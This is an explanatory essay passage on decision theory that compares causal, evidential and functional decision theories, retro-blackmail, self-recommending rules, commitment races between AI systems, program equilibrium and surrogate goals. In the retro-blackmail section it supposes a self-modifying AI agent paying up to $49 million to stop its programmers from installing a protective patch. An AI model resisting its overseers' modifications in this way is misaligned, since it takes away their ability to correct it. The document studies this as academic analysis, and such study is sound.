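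Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in its code, so he releases the virus. If the agent learns of the danger *before* he gets the code, it has a good defence under CDT, which is to rewrite itself to refuse all such demands. He will then find that blackmailing it would only cost him money.

In the version Soares and Fallenstein call retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code and makes his prediction from that. The agent knows this and can rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus.

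Let *d* be the agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus. A CDT agent treats *d* as fixed, because rewriting itself now cannot alter the code the researcher already holds. Its expected loss is 150*d* million dollars if it rewrites itself to refuse, and 100*d* million if it stays as it is. By this calculation, the rewrite adds 50*d* million to the expected loss without making the release less likely, so the agent stays as it is. The researcher predicts this from the original code and releases the virus.

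If the agent is sure that the virus is coming, it will even pay to stay unprotected. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if its programmers were about to install the protection as a patch, the agent might give up $49 million to stop them. It would then pay the blackmailer $100 million, losing $149 million in total, $1 million less than it expects to lose with the patch.

An agent that treats the prediction as tied to its own choice reasons that the researcher is working out how its original code would respond to exactly this offer of protection, and that he will get the answer right. If it accepts, he will have foreseen that it would accept and refuse to pay, so there will be no virus. If it declines, he will have foreseen that too, and it will lose $100 million. It therefore accepts, and would pay nearly $100 million for the patch if it had to.

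| | Expected loss with protection | Expected loss without | Value of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent, sure that the virus is coming | $150 million | $100 million | −$50 million |
| Agent that ties the prediction to its choice | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |

No agent suffers the $150 million loss in the first row if the researcher's predictions are perfect and he acts on them as described. If an agent accepted the protection, its original code led it to accept, and the researcher would have left it alone.

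A CDT agent could not have avoided the blackmail by acting sooner. Its original code already exists when it starts running, and nothing it does can cause that code to have been different. Its programmers could have helped, because they wrote that code. By CDT's own standard, programmers who expect this kind of blackmail should build an agent that refuses to pay.

The case depends on the researcher ignoring the new code. Suppose the agent expects him to release the virus, but thinks there is a probability *s* that he will look at the new code first. Protection then saves the agent $100 million with probability *s* and costs it $50 million otherwise, so a CDT agent will accept protection if *s* is above one third. An agent that can send the blackmailer proof of its rewrite is therefore much safer than the one in the story, though a blackmailer who understood this would have a reason not to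 open the message.

### Theories that do not recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem. One can therefore use a method to decide whether to adopt it. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls a decision rule *self-recommending* if, given a person's beliefs and values, the rule ranks the way its followers would behave at least as high as any other way of behaving. Soares and Fallenstein call a theory that fails this test unstable under reflection.

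Some failures are not evidence against a decision rule, because they come from a person's poor memory or self-control. A woman who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget it before she can bet, would do well to commit now to betting on heads. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar would do best to go and not drink, but should stay at home if he expects to give in. Meacham excludes such cases by considering only people who will continue to update their beliefs properly, keep the same values and expect to stick to their rule. Even for them, neither CDT nor EDT always recommends itself.

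Meacham's example for CDT involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any one piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. By CDT's own standard, she would have done far better to follow a rule of taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping.

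EDT is unstable because an evidential decision theorist's standard of comparison shifts as she learns things. Soares and Fallenstein show this with another blackmail case. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal has happened and predicts the agent perfectly sends it a message asking for $100 million. He explains that he sends the message only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will not pay.

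An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But paying does not prevent a scandal. An agent that pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million plus 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of only 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000. Before any message arrives, an EDT agent can compare these losses and will want to rewrite itself to refuse.

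Small bets can have the same effect. In an example Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. EDT favours the Red Sox whichever prediction she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She can therefore expect to finish the series $7 down. If she could bind herself before hearing any predictions, she would bet on the Yankees every time and expect to finish $7 up.

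When a CDT agent rewrites itself, it therefore treats predictions based on its old state as fixed, even if it does not know what they were. An EDT agent can still take those unknown predictions into account, because it treats only what it has already learned as fixed. In Meacham's example, a predictor fills Newcomb's boxes before the player is born. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself still takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while an evidential one takes one box and gets the million. But if the player is born already knowing what the boxes contain, EDT also gives her no reason to bind herself to taking one.

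The successor of CDT is more stable than CDT because its dividing line never moves, so there is no drift to prevent. But an agent using it still pays the retro-blackmailer, which shows that a decision procedure can serve an agent badly even when it gives the agent no reason to replace it.

### Is it a fault in CDT?

In 2004, Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the standard theories, arguing that cases like Satan's Apple show that binding is useful and that an agent's inability to bind itself is no defect in its decision theory. Meacham replies that an agent that can bind itself has more options, so it faces a different problem, and its success there does not excuse a bad result in the original one. Omniscience would also be useful, but the fact that an omniscient person would have avoided the trouble does not excuse a theory's bad advice to ordinary people. The excuse would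 be stronger if every theory failed without binding, but Meacham can describe rules that do not. Under one of them, an agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do at the outset.

In any case, this defence does not cover retro-blackmail, where the agent is perfectly able to bind itself and chooses not to.

A defender of CDT can say instead that CDT is a theory of which acts are rational, and that adopting a new decision procedure is also an act. If the act has good effects, CDT should recommend it. Many utilitarians likewise accept that people may do more good by not calculating the utility of everything they do, but don't conclude that utilitarianism is false. This defence of CDT applies Parfit's position in the dispute about dispositions to whole decision procedures.

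The defender can add that, under any theory, followers should abandon it if the reward for doing so is large enough. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in *Timeless Decision Theory* with the Alphabetical Box example, in which the agent profits from choosing options by alphabetical order. Nobody thinks this makes alphabetical order a good way to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair because the predictor rewards how the agent decides, not just what it chooses. But the demon in Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge rewards would-be two-boxers whatever method they use to decide, so even a follower of Yudkowsky and Soares who expected to meet only that demon would have reason to become a would-be two-boxer. The fact that CDT sometimes recommends its own replacement is therefore weak evidence against it.

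Soares and Fallenstein, however, ask the narrower question of whether programmers could build a CDT agent and leave it to repair its own decision procedure. Retro-blackmail shows that the repairs would stop too soon, and distinguishing acts from procedures doesn't change that. A defender of CDT can accept this conclusion, since programmers who reason causally would also choose to build something else.

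The defender denies that the agent, once built, makes a mistake by declining the protection. The researcher already has the old code, and the agent cannot change what follows from it. If he is going to release the virus, the agent is $50 million better off unprotected, and if he isn't, the protection makes no difference. This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, with "accept the protection" in place of "take one box". Someone who finds it convincing there should find it convincing here too. Someone who rejects it there because an accurate prediction and the choice it concerns do not vary separately will reject it here for the same reason.

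A CDT agent facing the retro-blackmailer has time to prepare, knows exactly what is coming and can change itself in any way it likes. It still loses $100 million, while an agent that reasoned differently would lose nothing. CDT's defenders therefore can't console themselves here with the thought that a well-prepared two-boxer would have committed herself in time, though retro-blackmail does not settle the old dispute.

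One possible escape lets the agent keep CDT. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses the suggestion that a CDT agent should wonder whether it is the real agent or a simulation that the predictor is running. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely. If it is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million, and if it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. Taking one box then has an expected benefit of $499,500. The same reasoning would make the agent accept protection from the retro-blackmailer, because accepting saves the real agent $100 million if the agent is the simulation and costs at most $50 million if it is the real agent.

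This works only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, which a purely selfish simulation would not. The predictor must also run something like the agent. Some predictors may only study the agent's code and prove a result about it, much as one can know that a sum is an even number without adding it up. Defenders of the idea can say that the agent should identify even with this kind of prediction, and suspect that it exists only in the predictor's mind. But an agent that thinks it might be any accurate prediction of itself will choose much as if it controlled all of them, and would then differ little from the agent in the second row of the table.

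## Can an agent get the benefits of commitment without modifying itself?

A hitchhiker who has reached town could ask what he would have bound himself to do in the desert, and then do it. He would need no contract, drug or rewritten code, only a theory of rational choice under which paying is the right act. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such theories, which differ in what the agent evaluates and from what standpoint.

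### Plans, strategies and dispositions

The standpoint matters because the best plan changes over time. Gauthier's early theory held, roughly, that it is rational to carry out an act if it was once best to plan it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that this does not specify when to evaluate the plan, and the answer in Newcomb's problem depends on when that is done.

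Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice relies on resolutions the agent has actually made. An agent that sees a good plan resolves to follow it, and later does what was best when it made the resolution. The hitchhiker has just enough time to resolve to pay, because he hears the driver's terms before she judges his face. But the player in Newcomb's problem usually gets no warning, so she has made no resolution when she first sees the boxes. A resolute chooser in her position therefore takes both.

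Meacham's theory needs no actual resolution. It evaluates complete strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem the agent might face. The value of a strategy *S* is

*V*(*S*) = Σ *c*₀(*w* : *S*) × *u*₀(*w*)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds *w*, *u*₀(*w*) is how much the agent initially valued *w*, and *c*₀(*w* : *S*) is how likely it initially thought *w* was if it followed *S*. The agent then does whatever the best strategy specifies for its present situation. What it has learned since the beginning affects which part of the strategy applies, but not which strategy is best. Meacham called the theory "committal" in a 2009 draft and "cohesive" in the published paper.

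The colon in the formula can stand for either a causal or an evidential connection, and Greene finds a problem with each. On the evidential reading, the theory implies that people should avoid smoking in the imaginary world where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. On the causal reading, one-boxing is the better strategy only if the prediction has not yet been made, so the agent must estimate the probability of that before taking any evidence into account. It is hard to see how anyone could do this. If the probability is below about 0.1%, the theory implies that the agent should two-box even against a nearly perfect predictor.

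Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory reworks Gauthier's idea. It evaluates dispositions by the effects of having them, including how predictors respond, and an act is acceptable if the best disposition would produce it. The theory therefore has to evaluate dispositions from a time early enough for them to make a difference.

Wolfgang Spohn instead keeps CDT and changes how the agent models its situation. In his reflexive version, the agent's causal model includes its own decision as a cause of both the act and the prediction. The agent still chooses an act from its present standpoint, but it takes into account its decision's influence on the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* groups this theory with functional decision theory because both put the agent upstream of the prediction.

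### Choosing the output of an algorithm

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy without first updating its beliefs on what it has just observed. Yudkowsky and Soares built functional decision theory (FDT) on similar ideas. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. It asks which output would have the best results.

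Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, they will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. A good predictor has something like a second calculator, a model that computes what the agent's function will return. So when an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, without believing that its choice sends a signal into the past. In the smoking case it smokes, because no prediction of its choice determines whether it has the lesion.

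| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Standpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute choice | A plan | When the agent made its resolution |
| Meacham's theory | A complete strategy | The agent's initial beliefs and values |
| Disposition-based theory | A disposition | Before others respond to the disposition |
| Reflexive CDT | An act | The present, with the agent's own decision in the model |
| Updateless theory | A policy | Before taking the latest observation into account |
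| FDT | An output of the agent's decision function | The present, without holding the observation fixed |

### Paying the driver, step by step

Suppose the driver is right about 99% of travellers, being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the lift costs $1,000. An FDT agent who has arrived in town reasons as follows.

1. The question is what his decision function returns when he is safely in town and able to pay.
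2. If it returns "pay", the driver will have foreseen this with 99% probability and given him the lift. His expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990.
3. If it returns "keep the money", the driver will have foreseen that with 99% probability and left him behind. His expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000.
4. The first figure is smaller, so he pays.

In the same position, a CDT or EDT agent compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing. The FDT agent also knows that he is safely in town, but he does not hold that fact fixed when he compares his options. He reasons that if his function returned "keep the money", he would probably not be in town.

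### When both boxes are transparent

This reasoning seems stranger in the transparent Newcomb problem, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in an early form. The player can see into both boxes, and she sees that both are full. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind *when she saw both boxes full*.

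CDT and EDT recommend that she take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. In the original problem, EDT recommends taking one box because her choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains, but here she can already see what is inside.

Under FDT, she should take only the million. If her function returns "one box" when she sees a full box, the predictor will probably have filled it. If the predictor errs, she finds the box empty and takes the $1,000. Her expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. If her function returns "both boxes", her expected winnings are 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

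An EDT agent would pay not to see the boxes. With a blindfold on, it would take one box and expect $990,000. Without one, it would take both and expect $11,000. The blindfold is therefore worth up to $979,000 to it, if the predictor knows about the blindfold. An FDT agent has no reason to avoid looking, and gains $10 on average by looking, since it can take the $1,000 when the other box is empty.

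The exact wording of the prediction matters because a player who sees whether the million is there might take one box only when it is missing. A predictor that forecast only whether she would take one box would then be wrong whichever choice it forecast. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) therefore lets predictions depend on the player's rule for responding to what she sees.

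Their paper draws decision problems as networks of causes, with the agent's rule as a separate point in the network, and compares six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
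| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |

The comparison separates two ideas that FDT combines. An agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent version because it chooses a rule without treating what it sees as fixed. An agent that chose a rule but still treated the full box as given would take both boxes. The second idea, that an agent controls every instance of its algorithm, makes a difference only against the copy. A hitchhiker can therefore have a reason to pay without accepting FDT's more contentious claims about algorithms.

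Yudkowsky and Soares note that the transparent problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, yet some philosophers would pay the driver in the hitchhiker's problem and take both boxes in the transparent one. They suggest that the hitchhiker's case has moral overtones, because keeping the money betrays someone who saved his life. If so, the common feeling that he should pay is weak support for FDT, since people may feel that he should pay out of gratitude rather than because the driver predicted his choice.

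### If one-boxers are right, is it because they are rich?

The main argument for these theories is that their followers do better. Defenders of one-boxing ask causal decision theorists, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis answered that the two-boxers never had the chance to get rich: "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had." Gibbard and Harper similarly argued that if a predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

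Meacham thinks this shows only that CDT is consistent. A causal decision theorist already considers one-boxing irrational, so she naturally describes the prize as a reward for irrationality. The transparent version is a stronger objection to using the argument to support EDT, because evidential decision theorists end up poor there too, and followers of some third theory can ask them the same question.

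Greene accepts this challenge and looks for a theory whose success generalises. He compares decision theorists to scientists who test treatments for a disease, and argues that they should judge theories by results instead of deriving them from intuitive axioms. His model is Schelling's work on coordination. Suppose two people in separate rooms win a prize if they name the same side of a coin. Choosing at random wins half the time, but most people say "heads" and do better. Schelling concluded that the most successful rule is rational, however people justify it.

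According to Greene, the two sides in Newcomb's problem are imagining different experiments. One varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, and those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. The other varies the decision theory and lets the predictor examine each kind of agent. Agents whose theory recommends one box tend to get $1,000,000, and the rest tend to get $1,000. Greene prefers the second because he finds it odd that rationality should be a handicap among agents with the same goals, abilities, accurate beliefs and luck.

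The experiments clarify the dispute but do not settle it. A causal decision theorist can still distinguish the best theory to have from the best act, as Parfit did with dispositions.

Greene's test also has a limit. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the agent's choice of theory could not have affected it, so Greene says the experiment would test whatever produced the agent. Sjölander's causal model has the same limit. FDT recommends taking one box even in this case, so its defenders need more than Greene's argument.

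Judging by results also requires a fair set of tests. Greene excludes problems that reward or punish people for the theory they hold. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude problems, such as Newcomb's Revenge, that punish a choice in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares believe FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem, but they admit that fairness is hard to define. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, but a CDT agent may not, even though the punishment depends only on what each agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair but have no general rule that excludes it.

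### A loss the agent can see coming

Under FDT, an agent should sometimes accept a disaster it could cheaply avoid. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, but she wrongly predicts this of 0.09% of people who would refuse.

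An agent that would pay loses $1,000, while one that would refuse has an expected loss of 0.09% of $1,000,000, or $900, so FDT recommends refusing. Suppose the blackmailer has misjudged the agent and started the program, and the agent knows this. It still refuses, and loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000. If her error rate were 0.11%, refusing would have an expected loss of $1,100, and the agent would pay.

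Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it is better to be the kind of agent that refuses. Among 10,000 such agents, about nine lose $1 million each, for a total of $9 million, while 10,000 agents that pay lose $10 million in total. Critics can accept these totals and still object that an agent holding the blackmail letter already knows it is one of the unlucky nine. This is Parfit's coconut objection again, though a defender of FDT does not have to say that the agent is stuck with a disposition that was once useful. According to FDT, refusing is the best choice even now, because the agent should still give weight to the situations it has learned it is not in. Someone who rejects that idea will still find the advice absurd after seeing the averages.

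### Imagining a different output

If a function returns "refuse" for a certain input, it does so by mathematical necessity. Asking what would have happened if it had returned "pay" is like asking what else would be true if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no good account of such questions.

They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about the consequences of unproved claims, even though some of those claims must be false. An agent that is still deliberating is in a similar position because it does not yet know what its function will return. It also only needs to work out how a predictor's forecast would differ, which people seem to manage when they know that someone is judging them.

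MacDermott and colleagues argue that a harder problem remains, which is that nobody can say even in principle how an FDT agent would discover what depends on its algorithm. An EDT agent can observe how similar agents' choices correlate with outcomes. A CDT agent can learn from an experiment that randomly assigns acts to similar agents. But no experiment can make a function return something it does not return. They suggest updateless EDT as a practical substitute. It needs only data on how different rules correlate with outcomes, and it seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers consider dubious, such as the smoking case.

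A related objection is that it is unclear when two things count as running the same algorithm. An exact copy of an agent obviously runs the same one, but the driver is a harder case. She does not reproduce the traveller's reasoning, and may only notice that he looks her in the eye. If he would have looked her in the eye whatever he later decided in town, her decision does not depend on his, and FDT gives him no reason to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for rough mental models and imperfect predictors, which weaken the dependence without removing it, but they leave open how an agent should measure it.

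### Letting the theories compete

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tested FDT by simulating populations in which successful agents multiply. In one simulation, 10,000 agents played prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. Each player scored 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 1. A third of the agents always cooperated, a third always defected, as CDT recommends, and a third followed FDT. Before playing, each agent received a signal of its partner's type that was right 90% of the time.

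The FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified their partner as another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation their expected score was 6.8, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. When the signal was right only 60% of the time, FDT agents never cooperated and did no better than defectors. They began to win when the signal's accuracy reached about 65%.

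Topper also ran the simulation with FDT agents starting as a small minority among defectors. The FDT agents eventually took over, and Topper concludes that CDT is vulnerable to invasion. But they started cooperating with each other only once the two groups were about equal in size. Until then both types defected, so FDT's growth must have come from random mutations, which kept turning members of the majority into other types. Without mutation, the defectors kept their lead of about nine to one. The simulation therefore doesn't solve the problem that Frank's honest people also faced, which is how cooperation starts when cooperators are rare.

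In a second simulation, agents faced the transparent Newcomb problem with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a 99% accurate predictor. FDT agents took over quickly. With random prizes and accuracies, they quickly dominated in three of six runs.

These results support the claim that FDT's followers prosper where others can tell how they will act. They do not show that paying or one-boxing is rational once the prediction has been made, because any agent with the same fixed habits would have spread just as well. The agents also could not fake their signals.

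An oddity in the first simulation illustrates the difficulty about sameness. FDT agents assumed that another FDT agent would act as they did only if it had received the same signal. Even in a population of only FDT agents, where every partner was certain to be one, they defected whenever the signal wrongly indicated that their partner was not an FDT agent. Topper acknowledges that agents with the same beliefs should have made the same choice, however they reached those beliefs.

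### Can CDT reach the same policies?

A CDT agent that thinks it may be the predictor's simulation can have a causal reason to take one box, as described earlier. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* examines how far this idea extends. The goal is to justify, within CDT, the policy an agent would have chosen in advance by EDT's standard.

Suppose a predictor is right 75% of the time. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and otherwise fills the box at random. The agent must then decide how likely it is to be the simulation. If it divides its confidence equally between heads and tails, the probability is 1/4, because tails produces one simulated agent and one real one. If it gives equal weight to each of the three agents it might be, the probability is 1/3. Even with the lower figure, taking one box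 has an expected benefit of 0.25 × $1,000,000 minus 0.75 × $1,000, or $249,250.

The paper extends this approach to looser kinds of dependence. In one example, a woman thinks that her twin's chance of cooperating rises smoothly from 1/6 to 5/6 as her own rises from 0 to 1. She can treat her twin as someone who runs three simulations of her, then does what most of them do with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Since the twin chooses twice, she may be the real woman or any of six simulations, and she gives each possibility a probability of 1/7.

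The paper proves that, under certain conditions, CDT permits the policy the agent would have chosen in advance, though it may also permit worse ones. In some cases where the other party's behaviour jumps as the agent's probabilities change, no reasonable way of assigning those probabilities always makes CDT compatible with the best policy. So a CDT agent can often, but not always, get the benefits of commitment by changing its beliefs about where it is.

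### What a person can do with such a theory

An agent can accept one of these theories without being able to follow it. Meacham notes that his own theory would have the alcoholic in his earlier example go to the bar, even if the alcoholic expects to start drinking there, because it evaluates strategies on the assumption that the agent follows them. Similarly, FDT may convince a hitchhiker that he ought to pay, but the driver wants to know whether he *will*. If he tends to ignore his principles when money is at stake, she should leave him behind.

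Guilt could make up the difference. Topper suggests that evolution and culture may have built trustworthiness into the way people reason, so that they behave somewhat like FDT agents without knowing the theory. Guilt also works when the theory gives an unclear answer. Once in town, the traveller might argue that FDT lets him keep the $1,000 because the driver read only his eyes and not his decision function, but he would still feel almost as guilty about cheating her.

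There are also commitments for which guilt is little use. Greene gives the example of a runner who cannot face her usual four laps and makes a deal with herself to run three. She is her own predictor, and if she predicts that after three laps she will decide to run the fourth, the deal no longer motivates her and she stays at home. Few people would feel guilty about running an extra lap. But if she really believes that it is rational to stop when she said she would, she may be able to expect to stop, and so go out for her run.

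## What happens when both sides can commit?

So far, the driver in the desert has read the traveller's face and responded to it, but she has made no commitment of her own. Suppose she became someone who leaves travellers behind unless they will give her everything they own. A traveller disposed to pay whatever the lift costs would then lose his savings. He would do better as someone who never pays more than $1,000, but only if she learned this before she committed to her terms. When both sides can choose their dispositions, each wants the other to adapt.

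### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or drive on. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses payoffs like these, with your payoff listed first.

| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| You drive on | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

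A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching wins. He can get 1 by swerving or −9 by driving on, so he swerves, and she gets 5. If both throw out their wheels before either has looked, both get −9.

When neither driver can see the other's choice in time to react, deciding whether to commit is itself a game of chicken. Suppose drivers always swerve if they keep their steering wheels, and one driver thinks the other will throw his out with probability *q*. Throwing out her wheel is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 9*q*, or 5 − 14*q*. Keeping it is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. She should commit only if *q* is below 1/6. If each commits with probability 1/6, neither can gain by changing, and they crash one time in 36. Drivers who could not commit, but drove on with probability 1/6, would do equally well.

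Bargainers can also commit themselves to incompatible demands. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands total 120%.

### The race to commit first

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this danger pushes agents to commit too early. The argument concerns agents that look only at the consequences of their acts and ignore how a situation came about. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters more.

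Which agent counts as committing first depends on what each one knows, not on clock time. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment before settling its own plans will adapt to it. Learning about the rival can therefore leave an agent worse off, which gives it a reason to commit while still ignorant. Adopting an updateless decision theory is like making many commitments at once, so an agent may rush into that too.

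Early commitments can clash even if both agents mean to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that each resolve to punish bullying, but use different theories of bargaining to define it. Suppose the agents, Ann and Ben, are dividing 100 units of a resource, and Ann can use all 100 but Ben can use only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, which is about 67 for Ann and 33 for Ben. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben to the Nash solution, they demand about 117 units between them, and each sees the other as a bully to punish.

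Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may commit before they understand the danger, because they would all benefit from thinking longer but each individually benefits from committing sooner. Others point out that people seldom ruin each other this way. Kokotajlo thinks this is partly because people cannot make themselves unyielding at will, whereas a program might only need to change its code.

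*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent agent could refuse to model its rival until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that the method might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating. Refusing to model a rival protects an agent from being pushed around, but two agents that both refuse are like the drivers who throw out their steering wheels without seeing each other do it.

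Commitment races remain a conjecture. The chicken game shows that agents can have a reason to commit quickly, but nobody has shown how often that reason would outweigh the value of waiting, and Kokotajlo was not certain the problem was big.

### Programs that read each other

A commitment can also depend on what the other side has committed to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives everyday examples. Each party to a contract agrees to honour it on condition that the other does. Sellers who promise to match any competitor's price remove the reason to undercut them, so they can all charge the monopoly price. This example also shows that cooperation between two parties may harm a third.

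*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) makes this idea exact. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an act. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players could submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two programs then cooperate, and with the payoffs used earlier for Frank's model, each player earns 4. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 2, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls a set of programs from which no player gains by switching a program equilibrium.

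Comparing two texts does not require predicting what either program will do, so the condition is not circular. But the condition makes cooperation fragile. If one programmer adds a blank space or a comment, the programs no longer match, and both defect even though they would have behaved identically.

Later programs check their opponent's behaviour instead of its wording. One of them defects unless it can find a proof, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this program DupocBot. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot. It is harder to see why it would cooperate with its own copy, since each seems to be waiting for the other.

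Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".

1. DupocBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of this statement.
2. The proof system can therefore establish that the statement is true if a short enough proof of it exists.
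3. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof does exist, as long as the limit is generous enough.
4. Each copy finds the proof and cooperates.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced this kind of cooperation, and Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised the theory in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The theory is one answer to Mintoff's worry that two conditional cooperators might wait for each other for ever.

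Another approach is to run the opponent's program and copy what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does what its opponent does against it. When two such programs play each other and that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations contains 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both players always cooperate. An unconditional defector exploits the program 5% of the time and gets an average payoff of 2.2, below the 4 it could have had by cooperating.

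With three players, each simulation may have to run two more. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that the simulations can then multiply faster than the random stopping ends them. All these programs also need good access to one another. In computer experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs with only partial information about one another sustained more cooperation the more they could learn.

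Two players who can read each other's code still have to settle on a bargain. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In chicken that minimum is 1, so programs can sustain a win for either driver, or a draw. The programs in the proof punish anyone who submits a different text by holding them to their minimum, which in chicken means driving on. If each driver submits such a program with herself as the winner, the texts differ, so both programs drive on and the drivers crash.

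### Threats against something harmless

Two sides that cannot be sure of avoiding a clash may still be able to make it less destructive. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes that a possible victim should make herself care about something that would otherwise not matter. Suppose Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her. She makes herself care just as strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still hand over her money, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, nobody dies. If Parfit's islanders had done this, the careless threat over a coconut might have led to someone making a sphere rather than setting off an explosion.

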